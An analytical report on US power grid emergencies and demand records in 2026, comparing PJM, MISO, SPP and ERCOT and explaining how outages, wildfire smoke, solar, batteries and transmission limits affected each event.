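Dajewski (2026), in *July Hot Weather Operations*, gave PJM's own account of the four days. With the earlier figures for July 2, it allows a direct comparison:

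| PJM | Early July | Mid-July |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average temperature, weighted by demand | 97°F | 93°F |
| Highest hourly demand, with demand response added back | 168,158 MW (July 2) | 159,021 MW (July 15) |
| Most generation out of service | 19,395 MW | 17,707 MW |
| Demand response called | About 6,100 MW on July 2 | None |
| Highest alert | EEA 2 | EEA 1 |

Both demand figures are preliminary. They are comparable because PJM did not call on demand response on July 15, so there were no load reductions to add back.

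PJM's power plants did only slightly better the second time. Outages reached 17,707 MW, or 9.7% of capacity, against a seasonal norm of about 12,800 MW. Even the lower of the two outage levels Dajewski reported, 15,248 MW, was well above the norm. PJM avoided an EEA 2 mainly because customers needed less power.

PJM had 180,200 MW of generation at the start of summer. Subtracting the worst outages leaves about 162,500 MW, 3,500 MW more than the July 15 peak. The same calculation for the July 2 peak gives a shortfall of 6,300 MW. Lower demand on July 15 accounts for over 9,000 MW of the almost 10,000 MW difference.

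A surplus of 3.5 GW wouldn't have covered both PJM's reserves and 6 GW of exports to MISO. PJM must therefore have had other help, such as imports from other neighbors, fewer outages at the peak hour, or more wind and solar output than it counts toward its summer capacity. About 5.5 GW of its generation also ran beyond pollution permit limits at some point in the heat wave, under a federal order of July 14.

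Moving power across the grid was also easier. PJM issued 19 warnings of possible local overloads or low voltages during the whole heat wave, compared with 28 on July 2 alone. Crowded lines still raised spot prices on July 15, according to *Largest US electric grid ramps up warnings amid hot temperatures* (McLaughlin, 2026).

### The effect of wildfire smoke

Smoke from fires in Minnesota and Canada drifted south across PJM's territory from July 15 to 17. The smoke sharply reduced visibility. Temperatures were 2 to 7°F below the previous day's forecasts, which Dajewski attributed largely to the smoke.

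Smoke particles absorb sunlight and scatter some of it back to space, so solar panels produce less power. Roofs, roads and walls also stay cooler, so air conditioners don't have to work as hard. Hanson reported lower output from solar plants in smoky areas and less demand for cooling in the mid-Atlantic. But owners of rooftop panels draw more power from the grid when smoke reduces their panels' output, which offsets some of the drop in demand from air conditioning.

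The smoke probably helped PJM on balance. PJM's highest average temperature was 4°F lower in mid-July than in early July, and its peak demand was about 9 GW lower, or a little over 2 GW per degree. This is a crude estimate, since humidity and the heat of the preceding days also affect demand. But it suggests that even 2°F of cooling would have cut PJM's demand by more than 4 GW. PJM's solar output during the record hour on July 2 was a little over 11 GW, so smoke would have had to block more than a third of a similar output to offset that reduction. The cooler air also reduced demand after sunset, when there was no solar output to lose.

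The benefit was hard to plan around. PJM decides which plants to start a day ahead, using forecasts of demand and solar output, and Dajewski listed the effect of smoke on both forecasts among the main challenges of the heat wave. If an operator expects too much demand, it starts plants it doesn't need, which costs money. If it expects too much solar power, it may start too few. The two errors partly offset each other in mid-July, but they might not on another day. For example, smoke high over a solar region far from the big cities could reduce supply without cooling many customers.

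PJM had issued its EEA 1 for July 16 at 4:25 pm on July 15, while demand was still climbing toward that day's peak. The smoke then held down temperatures and demand, and July 15 remained the busiest day of the heat wave.

### MISO's alerts in late July

Heat returned to MISO at the end of the month. By July 27 all three of its regions were under hot weather alerts, with temperatures expected to pass 100°F (Micek, 2026, S&P Global). The Central region's alert ran through July 28 and the other two through July 29. These alerts were routine and well below Step 1.

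MISO forecast a peak of 125.5 GW for July 27, about 5 GW more than on July 15 and less than 2 GW short of its record. The Central region was under a severe weather alert that day for thunderstorms with damaging winds and large hail. Such storms can cut demand by cooling the air, but they can also bring down power lines. MISO expected demand to drop to about 119 GW on July 28 and 103.5 GW by August 1.

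On August 19 J.T. Smith, MISO's head of system operations, briefed Missouri's utility regulators. His slides described what each emergency step allows MISO to do, but they didn't review July 15 or show how much demand response MISO had called on or received. Those figures would help show how much MISO depended on its neighbors to get through that evening safely, and they matter more because its emergency capacity responded weakly in June 2025.

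## The highest-level alert in the SPP region on July 20

On July 20, SPP declared a level 3 Energy Emergency Alert (EEA 3) for the western part of its territory. That was one level above PJM's July 2 alert and MISO's July 15 alert, and it meant SPP might have to order rolling blackouts. SPP didn't order any and probably left EEA 3 within an hour. A week later, the much larger eastern part of SPP used more electricity than ever before, under an advisory that counts as normal operations.

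### Two grids under one operator

SPP expanded into the West on April 1, 2026, when it began running the transmission grid for several organizations there. This made it the first operator with markets in both of the country's largest synchronized networks, according to the trade publication RTO Insider. The generators in the western network don't turn in step with those in the eastern one, so alternating current can't flow directly between the two networks. Power has to cross through DC ties, stations that convert it to direct current and back, and each tie can carry only a fixed amount.

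SPP planned a single market that would jointly choose which power plants run on both sides and how much power flows over the ties. It still has to match supply and demand separately in its East and West balancing areas, one in each network. Spare plants in Oklahoma can therefore help Colorado only up to the capacity of the ties.

SPP's West is much smaller than its East, with 166 generating plants, 507 substations and 12,552 miles of transmission lines, compared with 1,013 plants, 5,205 substations and 72,979 miles in the East. If demand is roughly in proportion, the West's peak is between a tenth and a sixth of the East's, or about 6 to 10 GW. This estimate is crude because power plants and substations vary widely in size.

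The alert covered parts of five western states: Wyoming, Colorado, Utah, Arizona and New Mexico. Early news reports overstated this area. *Grid operator in US central states warns of potential rolling blackouts* (McLaughlin, 2026), a Reuters story from that evening, described an emergency across 14 central states from North Dakota to Louisiana, which is roughly SPP's eastern area. FOX 4's *Regional electric grid operator warns electric partners in five western US states* carries an editor's note correcting the number of states.

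### From EEA 1 to EEA 3 in 29 minutes

On the evening of July 19, SPP announced a Conservative Operations Advisory for the West, starting at 11 am Central time the next day. It warned that demand might be high, that output from wind and other weather-dependent sources might be low before the peak, and that more plants might break down. The notice, reposted in NMPP Energy's *SPP Declares Conservative Operations Advisory for the West Balancing Authority (BA) area* (2026), included no requests to the public, but SPP said it might order plants to start earlier than its normal day-ahead schedule required.

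SPP had already issued a milder advisory for the West in early June, citing more forced outages and possible low wind and solar output, according to NMPP Energy.

The fullest timeline of July 20 is in *Southwest Power Pool narrowly avoids blackouts* (Montalbano, 2026), a post for the Independence Institute, a free-market think tank in Colorado. The last three times in the table are based on a correction to that timeline.

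| Central time | Time in Colorado | SPP's alert level in the West |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 am | 10:00 am | Conservative Operations Advisory |
| 4:38 pm | 3:38 pm | EEA 1 |
| 5:07 pm | 4:07 pm | EEA 3 |
| About 6:00 pm | About 5:00 pm | EEA 2 |
| About 6:50 pm | About 5:50 pm | EEA 1 |
| Approaching 10:00 pm | Approaching 9:00 pm | Conservative Operations Advisory |

Montalbano labels the last three times Eastern, which can't be right, because the EEA 3 would then have ended at 6 pm, seven minutes before it began. The times are probably Central, which SPP uses in its notices, in which case the EEA 3 lasted a little under an hour. If they are Mountain, it lasted nearly two hours. McLaughlin's report that SPP lowered the threat level "a couple of hours later" fits either time zone.

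NERC's standard let SPP skip EEA 2 when raising its alert level. The level could jump quickly because, if a plant fails during an EEA 1, the replacement power has to come from the operating reserves, and EEA 2 measures may be too slow to avoid drawing on those reserves. SPP went from EEA 1 to EEA 3 in 29 minutes, while in PJM, for example, even the fastest demand response customers get 30 minutes' notice.

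SPP ran short of operating reserves. McLaughlin reported that SPP had used some or all of them to serve demand. SPP's definition of an EEA 3 implies that it had also called for help from others with which it shares reserves. Every customer still had power, but another large failure could have forced SPP to cut power to some of them.

Platte River Power Authority, which supplies Estes Park, Fort Collins, Longmont and Loveland in northern Colorado, responded to the emergency by asking customers to turn up their thermostats and put off running dishwashers, washing machines and dryers until 9 pm.

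The Energy Secretary issued an emergency order for SPP the same day, but it did not take effect until 11:59 pm Eastern, when the worst was over. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-36* (2026) confirms that SPP had declared an EEA 3 and an EEA 2 that day.

SPP kept extending the western advisory, eventually to August 6, according to the American Public Power Association. Micek reported that SPP ended an EEA 2 in the West on July 24, but that date is probably a mistake. It would mean that there was a second emergency or that the first lasted four days, and Montalbano reported that the West was back under the ordinary advisory by July 22.

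### Why the West ran short

SPP doesn't appear to have published a review of what went wrong on July 20 or said how many megawatts it was short. The available explanations come from that day and the days just after. Platte River Power Authority blamed widespread heat, an increase in plant outages, and low wind and solar production across SPP's western area in *High temperatures, resource outages impacting energy supply*. McLaughlin reported that several power plants had unexpectedly tripped offline.

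Montalbano blamed wind and solar, saying they "did not show up to work", but in the same post relayed an RTO Insider report that a 250 MW coal plant failed just as solar output was falling and demand was peaking. The report didn't identify the plant.

Low wind alone doesn't explain the speed of the emergency well, because SPP had warned of low wind the evening before and had most of a day to get other plants ready. A sudden plant failure fits the 29-minute jump better.

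Sunset doesn't explain it either. The EEA 3 in Colorado began at 4:07 pm, more than four hours before sunset, and SPP was back at EEA 1 before the sun went down, whichever time zone Montalbano's figures are in. MISO's trouble on July 15, by contrast, came in the evening as its solar output faded. If solar output in Colorado fell sharply on the afternoon of July 20, clouds are a likelier cause than nightfall.

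Most plausibly, heat and weak wind left the West with little spare power, and plant failures then used up its reserves. Hourly output figures for the West's wind, solar and coal plants would show how much each contributed, and whether Montalbano is right to guess that SPP called on Craig Unit 1, a 446 MW coal plant in Colorado that a federal order has kept available. SPP had used the unit during an energy alert in April and again from July 2 to 6.

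The small size of SPP's West made any failure worse. If its demand was 6 to 10 GW, a 250 MW plant was supplying 2.5% to 4% of it. PJM would have had to lose 4 to 7 GW at once to lose the same share at its July 2 peak. In SPP's East, 250 MW is less than 0.5% of peak demand.

Suppose a grid with 7,000 MW of demand holds 350 MW of reserves, and a 250 MW plant fails. The operator covers the loss from its reserves and has 100 MW left. A 100 MW drop in wind output would use up the rest, and the operator would then have to find more power or cut off customers if anything else went wrong. A grid with eight times the demand and reserves would still have 2,450 MW in reserve after the same two losses.

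McLaughlin's other explanation, "record demand", has little support. SPP had warned only that demand might be high, and the East didn't break its 2023 record until the following week. The West may well have had its highest demand since joining SPP, but it had joined less than four months earlier, so almost any hot week in July would have set a record.

SPP has asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to approve "stop-gap" requirements meant to ensure that utilities in its western area line up enough supply (Howland, 2026, *SPP’s ‘stop-gap’ resource adequacy plan for Western balancing area panned at FERC*). SPP's own market monitor asked FERC to reject them, partly because it thinks they would stifle markets. The Western Area Power Administration, which sells power from federal dams, also opposes parts of the plan.

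### The eastern record on July 27

Demand in SPP's East reached a record 58.127 GW at 4:47 pm Central on July 27, slightly below the 58.53 GW SPP had forecast. An SPP spokesperson reported no significant issues during the peak, according to S&P Global's *SPP sets all-time peakload record of 58.127 GW* (2026). The East was under a Resource Advisory, one level below the advisory in the West.

The margin over the previous record is less certain. S&P Global reported that the new peak was 369 MW above the old one, set on August 21, 2023. But the day before the report, Micek had given the 2023 record as 56.184 GW, which would make the increase 1,943 MW. The smaller margin seems to come from a preliminary reading of 56.553 GW at 4:50 pm, which is exactly 369 MW above the old record. Demand can't have fallen by almost 1.6 GW in the three minutes after the peak, so SPP probably measured the two July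 figures differently. The increase was 0.7% if the preliminary reading is comparable with the 2023 record, and 3.5% if the final figure is.

New solar plants raised solar output to more than 2.1 GW around the peak, from 130 MW at the 2023 peak. That increase was enough to cover even the larger estimate of the growth in demand, though it would not have been available after dark.

The heat still made power expensive in the northern part of the East. The day-ahead price there for July 27 averaged $115 per megawatt-hour in on-peak hours, which cover the daytime and evening, and $199 in off-peak hours, which are mostly overnight. Off-peak power is normally cheaper because people use less of it. In the southern part, the on-peak price was only $48. A price gap like this between areas usually means that transmission lines are too full to carry more cheap power to where it is needed.

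At about 4:20 pm the next day, the spot price was above $550 in the north and about minus $56 in the West. A negative price means sellers are paying others to take their power, usually because there is more of it nearby than customers can use and transmission lines can carry away. Eight days after the West's EEA 3, at almost the same time of day, at least part of the West had surplus power, though the western advisory was still in force.

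An operator's alert level therefore depends on how much supply it can get to a particular area at a particular hour, and high demand is only one of the things that can reduce the margin. SPP's demand peaked for the summer on July 27, far above its July 20 level, but the danger of blackouts was greater on July 20, when SPP issued its most serious alert of the summer.

### Whether data centers played a part

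The explanations that SPP, Platte River and Reuters gave for July 20 don't mention data centers. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-37* (2026), a second emergency order issued on July 26, describes SPP's situation and mentions data centers only as a possible source of backup power.

Any data center running in the West that afternoon still added to demand and so reduced the margin SPP had before the plants failed. On a grid of 6 to 10 GW, one large campus could reduce that margin as much as the loss of the coal plant did. It is unclear how much power data centers and other large loads were drawing in the West on July 20, so their share of the strain can't be estimated.

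However, data centers are a poor explanation for the emergency itself, because their demand is nearly flat, while reserves ran short within half an hour and recovered the same evening. Plant failures and weak wind in a small area are enough to explain that pattern.

The same uncertainty applies to the eastern record. S&P Global reported that average temperatures across SPP on July 27 were the highest since August 24, 2023, which was three days after the previous demand record. Much of the demand was therefore probably for air conditioning, though new large loads may account for some of the growth since 2023.

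SPP does expect more data centers. In June, FERC approved a new SPP transmission service meant to connect them and other large loads quickly, according to Howland's *FERC approves SPP non-firm, large-load transmission service* (2026). In return, customers accept that SPP can cut their service when supply is tight. On an afternoon like July 20, cutting 250 MW of such demand would have added as much to SPP's reserves as getting the lost coal plant back.

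## The Texas record of July 22 and the August that followed

On July 21, the day after SPP's emergency in the West, Texas broke its demand record from August 2023. The next day it broke the new record by almost 4 GW, with demand reaching about 91 GW between 5 and 6 pm. ERCOT made no conservation appeal and declared no energy emergency. At the peak it had more than 20 GW of spare capacity, according to The Texas Tribune. ERCOT would declare an EEA 1 only if operating reserves, a narrower measure than spare capacity, fell below 2.5 GW.

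ERCOT (2026) issued only two notices to the market in July, one about a solar storm and one about a scheduling calculation that didn't finish on time. It also ordered 22 generating units to run when their owners hadn't planned to run them, mostly to ensure enough capacity. Those orders totaled 422 unit-hours, equivalent to one unit running for a little more than half the month.

Thunderstorms with gusts of up to 67 miles an hour cut off power to about 11,000 customers in Houston on July 22, according to S&P Global's *Triple-digit high temperatures boost Texas power grid to new peakload records* (2026). The outages were not due to a lack of supply.

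### Three figures for the same peak

News reports and ERCOT documents give three different numbers for the July 22 record, all valid measurements of the same hour. The last column compares each with the official 2023 record of 85,508 MW.

| Figure for July 22 | What it measures | Rise over 85,508 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 91,308 MW | The highest real-time reading | 5,800 MW (6.8%) |
| 91,134 MW | The average from 5 to 6 pm, from preliminary settlement data | 5,626 MW (6.6%) |
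| 91,089 MW | The hourly record ERCOT was using in mid-August | 5,581 MW (6.5%) |

The two hourly figures differ by only 45 MW, probably because they come from different batches of data. ERCOT refines its figures as it settles the market, using meter readings to work out who owes what. Its July overview gives the peak as 91,134 MW but the rise as 5,581 MW, which is correct only for a peak of 91,089 MW. ERCOT apparently updated only one of the two numbers.

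The 2023 record is an hourly average, so it is best compared with the other hourly figures, which show a rise of about 5,600 MW. The 5,800 MW rise in the first row compares a momentary reading with an hourly average.

The same mismatch produced a false record two years earlier. *ERCOT breaks all-time demand record Tuesday* (Terry, 2024) reported a reading of 85,931 MW on August 20, 2024, above the 2023 record. But ERCOT (2025) later published an hourly figure of 85,245 MW for that day, so the 2023 record stood. The 2026 real-time reading was 5,377 MW, or 6.3%, higher than the 2024 real-time reading. The 2023 figure has also changed slightly, and Woodfin gave it as 85,464 MW in his outlook for the summer.

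These figures exclude the power that batteries draw when they charge. ERCOT stopped counting it in its public demand figures on December 5, 2025, when it introduced a new market design, according to Grid Status' *Another Record Bites the Dust* (2026). The omission would have made little difference in earlier years, because power was usually too expensive at the peak for batteries to charge. In late July 2026 power was cheap, and batteries drew between just under 500 MW and more than 2 GW at the daily peaks. Grid Status found that, with charging included, demand was higher on July 30 than on July 22, the day of the record.

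ERCOT's operations staff had forecast a peak of 92,211 MW, which was close to the actual figure. In spring, Texas RE (2026), the regional body that oversees reliability standards in Texas, had listed forecasts of 83,224 MW for a typical summer and 90,387 MW for a one-in-ten summer. The July 22 peak exceeded both of those forecasts.

### July 22 from noon to 10 pm

Demand passed the previous day's record just after noon and kept climbing, well above ERCOT's forecast. Solar output reached 33,634 MW during the day but had fallen by about 5 GW by the time demand peaked.

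| Time | Demand and supply | Real-time price |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 pm | Demand peaks. Gas supplies about 48% and solar 28,712 MW, or 31.5%. Batteries are charging on balance. | Below $30 per megawatt-hour |
| About 8 pm | Net load reaches a record 75,733 MW. Gas supplies about 55% and batteries about 11,400 MW. | Still below the day-ahead price |
| 9 pm | Batteries supply 11.9% of demand. | |
| About 10 pm | Battery output falls off. | Up to $378 per megawatt-hour |

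The solar and battery figures come from *Despite record summer demand, solar, storage kept ERCOT prices low* by Wamsted and Feaster (2026), analysts at IEEFA, a research group that favors a shift to renewable energy. The gas share at the peak comes from *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record, exceeding 91 GW* by Mey (2026).

Battery output peaked at 11,980 MW that evening, a record at the time. At 8 pm batteries were the second-largest source of power in Texas, behind gas but ahead of coal and nuclear. Three hours earlier they had been adding to demand by charging. Joshua Rhodes, an energy researcher at the University of Texas, told S&P Global that so much power was available at the all-time peak that batteries were still charging.

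### Why 8 pm was harder than 6 pm

At 6 pm, demand minus solar output was about 62.4 GW, and any wind generation made net load lower still. By 8 pm, net load had risen to 75.7 GW. Sources other than wind and solar therefore had to supply at least 13 GW more than two hours earlier, even though total demand had fallen.

Batteries covered most of that increase, supplying 11.4 GW at 8 pm as solar output was disappearing and wind output was very low. Gas, coal and nuclear plants therefore had to supply roughly 64 GW, not much more than at 6 pm.

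The previous net load record, 68,398 MW, was set on a cold morning in February 2025. The new record was 10.7% higher, while the demand record rose by only about 6.5%. Solar growth had made afternoon demand much easier to meet but had not helped after sunset.

Batteries have to recharge, and those in Texas tend to hold only enough energy for one or two hours at full power, according to Grid Status. Texas had 21,564 MW of batteries in July, which would store about 22,000 to 43,000 megawatt-hours when fully charged. At 12,000 MW, the level they reached on July 22, they could run for roughly two to three and a half hours. This fits what happened that evening, when solar faded between 6 and 9 pm and batteries were running down by about 10 pm.

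Prices rose at that point. The real-time price of non-spinning reserves, which come from plants and batteries that can start up within half an hour, reached $325. Spare capacity was evidently thinner than in the afternoon, but both this price and the $378 for energy were far below ERCOT's $5,000 limit.

### August was busier, but its peaks were slightly lower

Rosenthal and Hast (2026) reported in *Texas Grid Predicts Record Demand as Heat Rises, Wind Power Sags* on August 18 that ERCOT expected peak demand to exceed the record of 91,089 MW every day from August 20 to 24, by nearly 1 GW toward the end of that period. Forecasters also expected wind output to drop by as much as 5 GW.

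Dallas reached 109°F on August 23 and 24, and its average temperature for the month was 4.1°F above normal, according to ERCOT's *Monthly Temperature & Precipitation Review August 2026* (2026). But demand stayed just short of the July 22 record. Heatmap's *The Texas Grid Has Had a Boring Summer Thanks to Batteries* (2026) reported demand above 90 GW at about 4 pm on August 24, and in late October Wamsted and Feaster still gave July 22 as the date of the record.

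August was nonetheless the harder month to supply. Its daily peaks averaged 87,810 MW, about 2,300 MW above the 2023 record, which was the highest hourly demand before 2026. Demand topped that record on 26 of the month's 31 days. It had already done so seven times in July, according to a post quoted by Utility Dive from Doug Lewin, who works on the Texas power market for Google.

Demand was also high around the clock. *Weekly average load in ERCOT continues near record high* (Mey, 2026) reports that it averaged 74.5 GW over the week ending August 22, including nights. The highest weekly average before 2026 was 70.0 GW, in 2023, and Texas exceeded that for six weeks in a row. Power plants had to run hard throughout those six weeks, with few cool days for repairs.

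ERCOT had still made no conservation appeal by August 26, whereas it made six in the last week of August 2023 alone. Batteries set another record, about 13,255 MW, on the evening of August 23. At about 4 pm the next day, with demand above 90 GW, power cost about $46 per megawatt-hour.

### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Wamsted and Feaster compared the two summers, counting prices from June 1 to September 30:

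| ERCOT | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar capacity | 22,153 MW | 41,185 MW |
| Battery capacity | 5,090 MW | 21,564 MW |
| Average daily peak demand in August | 82,698 MW | 87,810 MW |
| Solar's share of supply at August's daily peaks | 13.6% | Almost 33% |
| Days with a day-ahead price above $125 per megawatt-hour | 75 | 5 |
| Highest day-ahead price per megawatt-hour | $4,213 | $229 |

Solar did more than keep up with demand at the peak. Going by these shares, it supplied about 11 GW at an average August peak in 2023 and about 29 GW in 2026, an increase of nearly 18 GW. Demand grew by 5 GW. All other sources together therefore had to supply roughly 13 GW less at the peak than they had three years earlier. (Solar output at the peak grew faster than capacity did, which suggests that the 2023 capacity figure includes plants finished after that summer.)

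Solar supplied nearly 10 GW at the August 2023 peak, according to S&P Global, and nearly 29 GW at the July 22 peak. With 2023's solar output and everything else unchanged, ERCOT would have had roughly 19 GW less on July 22, which would have used up almost all of its spare capacity. At 8 pm that day, the batteries of 2023 could have supplied at most 5 GW, less than half of what batteries actually supplied.

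The counterfactual shows that ERCOT's comfortable margin depended heavily on capacity it didn't have in 2023, though it holds everything else fixed. Without so much cheap solar power, prices would have been higher, and companies might have built more gas plants or kept old ones open.

Potomac Economics, which monitors the ERCOT and MISO markets, found that price spikes in ERCOT were 40% less frequent in the summer of 2025 than in the summer of 2024. It attributed the drop to additional batteries.

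Lewin contrasted Texas with PJM, which had declared an emergency near its own record. "The difference? Solar," he wrote. Solar does explain a large part of the difference, as it met less than a tenth of PJM's demand in its record hour, against almost a third in Texas. But Lewin's explanation leaves out PJM's unusually high plant outages and the crowded lines into Maryland and Virginia. It also leaves out gas, which was the largest source of power in Texas at both 6 and 8 pm.

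### Other reasons prices stayed low

Natural gas at the Houston Ship Channel, a main trading point, cost about $2.45 per million British thermal units (Btu) on July 21 and 22, compared with a five-year average of about $3.60 for those dates. Campbell Faulkner, a commodity broker, told S&P Global that Texas had a lot of gas available, some of it a by-product of drilling for oil.

A gas plant burns roughly 7 to 10 million Btu to produce a megawatt-hour, so the discount saved it perhaps $8 to $11 per megawatt-hour. That saving matters on an ordinary day, but it can't explain why the real-time price in the peak hour was below $30, compared with nearly $2,400 in the peak hour of August 2023. Prices that high are a sign of scarcity and have little to do with the cost of fuel.

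The weather helped somewhat more. ERCOT's population-weighted average temperature was 91.5°F on July 22, well above normal but below the record of 93.8°F set in July 2022. From July 21 to 22, it rose 1.6°F and peak demand rose 3.8 GW. At that ratio, the heat of 2022 would have added about 5 GW to the peak. This estimate is rough because it uses only two days, and part of the second day's increase came from buildings that were already warm. But the spare capacity at 6 pm was several times that amount. Prices also stayed low in August, which was Dallas's third-warmest August since 1899.

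Some large customers also cut their demand to reduce their charges, as in PJM. In Texas, their share of the cost of transmission lines depends on how much power they use during the highest-demand interval of each month from June to September. Woodfin put these cuts at about 4,300 MW during the 2025 peaks.

If customers cut 4,300 MW on July 22, demand would have been about 95 GW without the cuts, and ERCOT would still have had about 16 GW to spare. ERCOT's record, unlike PJM's unrestricted peak, doesn't add back customer cuts, so the two aren't directly comparable.

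These cuts probably helped less at 8 pm. Once the monthly peak has passed, a customer has no transmission charge left to avoid that evening and may well return to full power while solar output is falling. After July 22 set a peak that looked hard to beat, customers also had less reason to cut back for the rest of July. Grid Status thought this was one reason demand ran so high at the end of the month. In August, customers had a new monthly peak to avoid, which may be part of the reason demand fell short of ERCOT's forecasts.

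Faulkner also credited ERCOT's maintenance planning and its new market design. Every five minutes, ERCOT now decides in a single calculation which plants and batteries should supply power and which should stay in reserve. A battery can switch between the two as the evening goes on. The design probably made the evening smoother, but it doesn't prevent shortages. On March 23, 2026, with the design in place and many plants down for spring maintenance, the price of non-spinning reserves reached $683, about twice the July 22 price, although demand was about 30 GW lower. Getting those plants back in service before summer may have mattered more than the new design.

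Cheap gas lowered the ordinary price of power, and milder heat and voluntary cuts reduced peak demand by several gigawatts. Each of these effects was much smaller than that of the 19 GW of additional solar output.

### Low wholesale prices and high bills

Texas households haven't seen much of this benefit. They pay about $181 a month for electricity, and residential prices have risen roughly 30% in five years (Radcliffe, 2026, *Gina Hinojosa puts ERCOT on notice as Texas braces for winter*). Hinojosa, who was elected governor in November, has promised to freeze rates.

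Rates in Texas are still below the national average. Bills are high partly because Texans use a lot of power and partly because bills also cover the cost of the wires, which can rise even when the wholesale price falls. In July, ERCOT counted about $55.5 billion of transmission projects at stages from engineering to construction. Many households also buy power on fixed-price contracts, so any savings from a calm summer reach them late, if at all.

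### Where Texas could still run short

A hot, still evening remains the main summer risk. ERCOT's most recent summer emergency, an EEA 2 on September 6, 2023, came when wind output was low, though demand that day was well below the record. Batteries would now help a great deal on such an evening, but less if clouds had kept them from charging fully or if the shortage lasted until midnight.

A week after the record, ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, told state senators that although the record week had been easy for the grid, he expected peaks to be "much more difficult" in two to three years if demand keeps growing rapidly and Texas doesn't add enough supply for the late evening. ERCOT expects demand to nearly double by 2032, but it is reworking that forecast, and the governor has since imposed a moratorium on new data center connections.

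Low prices make the problem harder to solve. Power plants in Texas earn money only when they sell power, so by keeping prices low this summer, solar and batteries also made new gas plants a worse investment. Walt Baum, who heads a trade association for gas generators, made this argument to The Texas Tribune. His members would gain from higher payments, but the incentive he described is real. The state has tried to offset it with low-interest loans. By late July, these had gone to eight gas projects totaling 5,000 MW, less than half of what batteries supplied on the evening of July 22.

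Batteries that run longer would also help. In July, ERCOT's list of planned projects included 166 GW of batteries that could store about 398 gigawatt-hours, or an average of 2.4 hours at full power. Many of these projects will probably never be built.

Winter is a different problem because demand can stay high all night and peak before sunrise. ERCOT's hourly demand peaked at 80,376 MW on February 20, 2025, with a reserve margin of only about 9.9%, according to Texas RE. That peak was almost 11 GW below the July 2026 record. The 20 GW of spare capacity on July 22 was about 22% of demand, though the two margins may not be calculated the same way.

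January 2026 was also tighter than July. Demand peaked at only 75,572 MW, but ERCOT issued an Emergency Notice on January 25 after losing generation and having trouble with transmission lines around San Antonio and Houston (ERCOT, 2026). In *System Operations Update*, Woodfin (2026) told ERCOT's board that staff had reviewed "tight conditions" on January 28 and were acting on what they had learned. ERCOT bought $41.04 million of reserves and related services in January's day-ahead market, compared with $9.85 million in July (ERCOT, 2026).

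A battery that runs out before dawn during a long freeze may have little cheap power to recharge with the next day. In *How El Niño Could Affect ERCOT This Winter*, a meteorologist told Trapnell that ERCOT's December briefing put the risk of an energy emergency higher this winter than last because demand has grown faster. Since the 2021 blackouts, Texas has required power plants to protect their equipment against cold, so a repeat on that scale is less likely.

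In West Texas, the problem is transmission lines. Before the summer, Woodfin told the board that ERCOT might need 26 new plans for lines that could overload, on top of about 60 it already had. Much of the growth prompting these new plans was in central and western Texas. Most of the plans could require ERCOT to cut off some local customers if a particular piece of equipment failed.

This didn't cause serious trouble on July 22. Demand was high nearly everywhere, so power flowed more evenly than on days when one region is much hotter than the rest. Grid Status found that crowded lines had little effect on prices, and ERCOT stayed within its most important transmission limits throughout July. But demand in Far West Texas is growing quickly, and in April ERCOT asked the transmission companies there for a list of every large customer they expected to connect within 30 months, so it could study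 how much power the lines into the region can safely carry.

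## PJM's emergencies in May and October

PJM ran short of power in May and October on days when demand was far below record levels. Texas, by contrast, had power to spare when it set its July record. In mid-May, PJM expected demand about a fifth below its July 2 peak, and in mid-October about a third below it. Both times it issued emergency alerts, called on demand response and obtained federal authority to move data centers onto their backup generators. Both episodes came in the months when owners shut power plants down for repairs.

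### May 18 to 20

On Thursday, May 14, PJM forecast a peak of about 129,300 MW for the following Monday, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). PJM recalled plants from maintenance that morning and gave owners until just after midnight on Monday to finish the work. By Sunday the forecast had risen to about 135,000 MW for both Monday and Tuesday, and PJM had issued an EEA 1.

PJM's head of operations asked the Energy Department for help the same day. Bryson (2026), in *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)*, wrote that PJM expected to have 40,400 MW of generation out of service on Monday and less than 5,800 MW of reserves at the peak. That was too little to meet its day-ahead reserve requirement. The reserve figure is roughly consistent with PJM's 180,200 MW of summer generation, which leaves 4,800 MW after subtracting those outages and 135,000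 MW of demand.

The 40,400 MW wasn't all maintenance, although Utility Dive's *PJM gets emergency approval to curtail data centers, large loads* (2026) described it as planned outages. Bryson called it only "generation outages", which would include breakdowns. PJM (2026) put its average forced outages over 13 months at 11,710 MW. If May 18 was typical, about 29,000 MW was out for scheduled work. (Utility Dive also gave daily forecasts of 134,027, 135,961 and 119,103 MW for Tuesday to Thursday, but they fit Monday to Wednesday better.)

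The Energy Department granted the request on Monday in *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026). Philadelphia reached 97°F and Richmond 96°F during the heat wave, while Chicago got no hotter than 79°F. Demand peaked at 136,222 MW at 5 pm on Tuesday, the second-highest May peak in over a decade, according to Dajewski's *Hot Weather Operations* (2026).

As in July, the trouble was worst around Baltimore, Washington and Virginia, because the lines into that area could carry only a limited amount of power. PJM called on about 710 MW of demand response there, starting at 2 pm on Monday and noon on Tuesday, and kept it in use until 9 pm or later. It did so on Monday partly to save some generators' limited running hours for the next two days, according to Utility Dive. On Tuesday it also called on 110 MW around Columbus, Ohio, because a transmission outage had left the remaining lines congested.

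Dajewski told PJM's members that losing a large plant or an important line serving the Baltimore, Washington and Virginia area would have forced PJM to use the backup generation order, a much more drastic step. No such failure occurred, and thunderstorms ended the heat on Wednesday afternoon.

### October 13 and 14

On Friday, October 9, PJM forecast a peak of about 104,000 MW for the following Tuesday, when owners had scheduled about 70,000 MW of generation to be out of service. It issued a Capacity Advisory, which warns up to five days ahead that PJM may recall plants and lines from repair. This was the first use of the procedure, according to *PJM Capacity Advisory Issued for Oct. 12-13* (2026) on PJM's news site, PJM Inside Lines. PJM's members had endorsed the procedure only in June, so its first use doesn't show that conditions in October were unprecedented.

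By Tuesday afternoon, PJM's forecast had risen sharply, to 112,447 MW for that day and 113,312 MW for Wednesday, October 14, according to PJM Inside Lines' *Operations Update* (2026). In *PJM, DOE Declare Energy Grid Emergency Amid Record-Breaking Warm Temperatures*, Trujillo (2026) attributed the alerts to high heat and demand. Souder described the weather as unseasonably warm "but not extreme". Both descriptions can be right, since a record high for mid-October can be an ordinary temperature for July.

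PJM extended a Maximum Generation Alert, the kind it had paired with an EEA 1 in May, through October 14. It called on demand response on both days and took back non-firm exports to its neighbors. It also recalled every plant on a maintenance outage, effective at noon on Wednesday. A new federal order let plants exceed their permits and again authorized backup generators, but PJM didn't use them.

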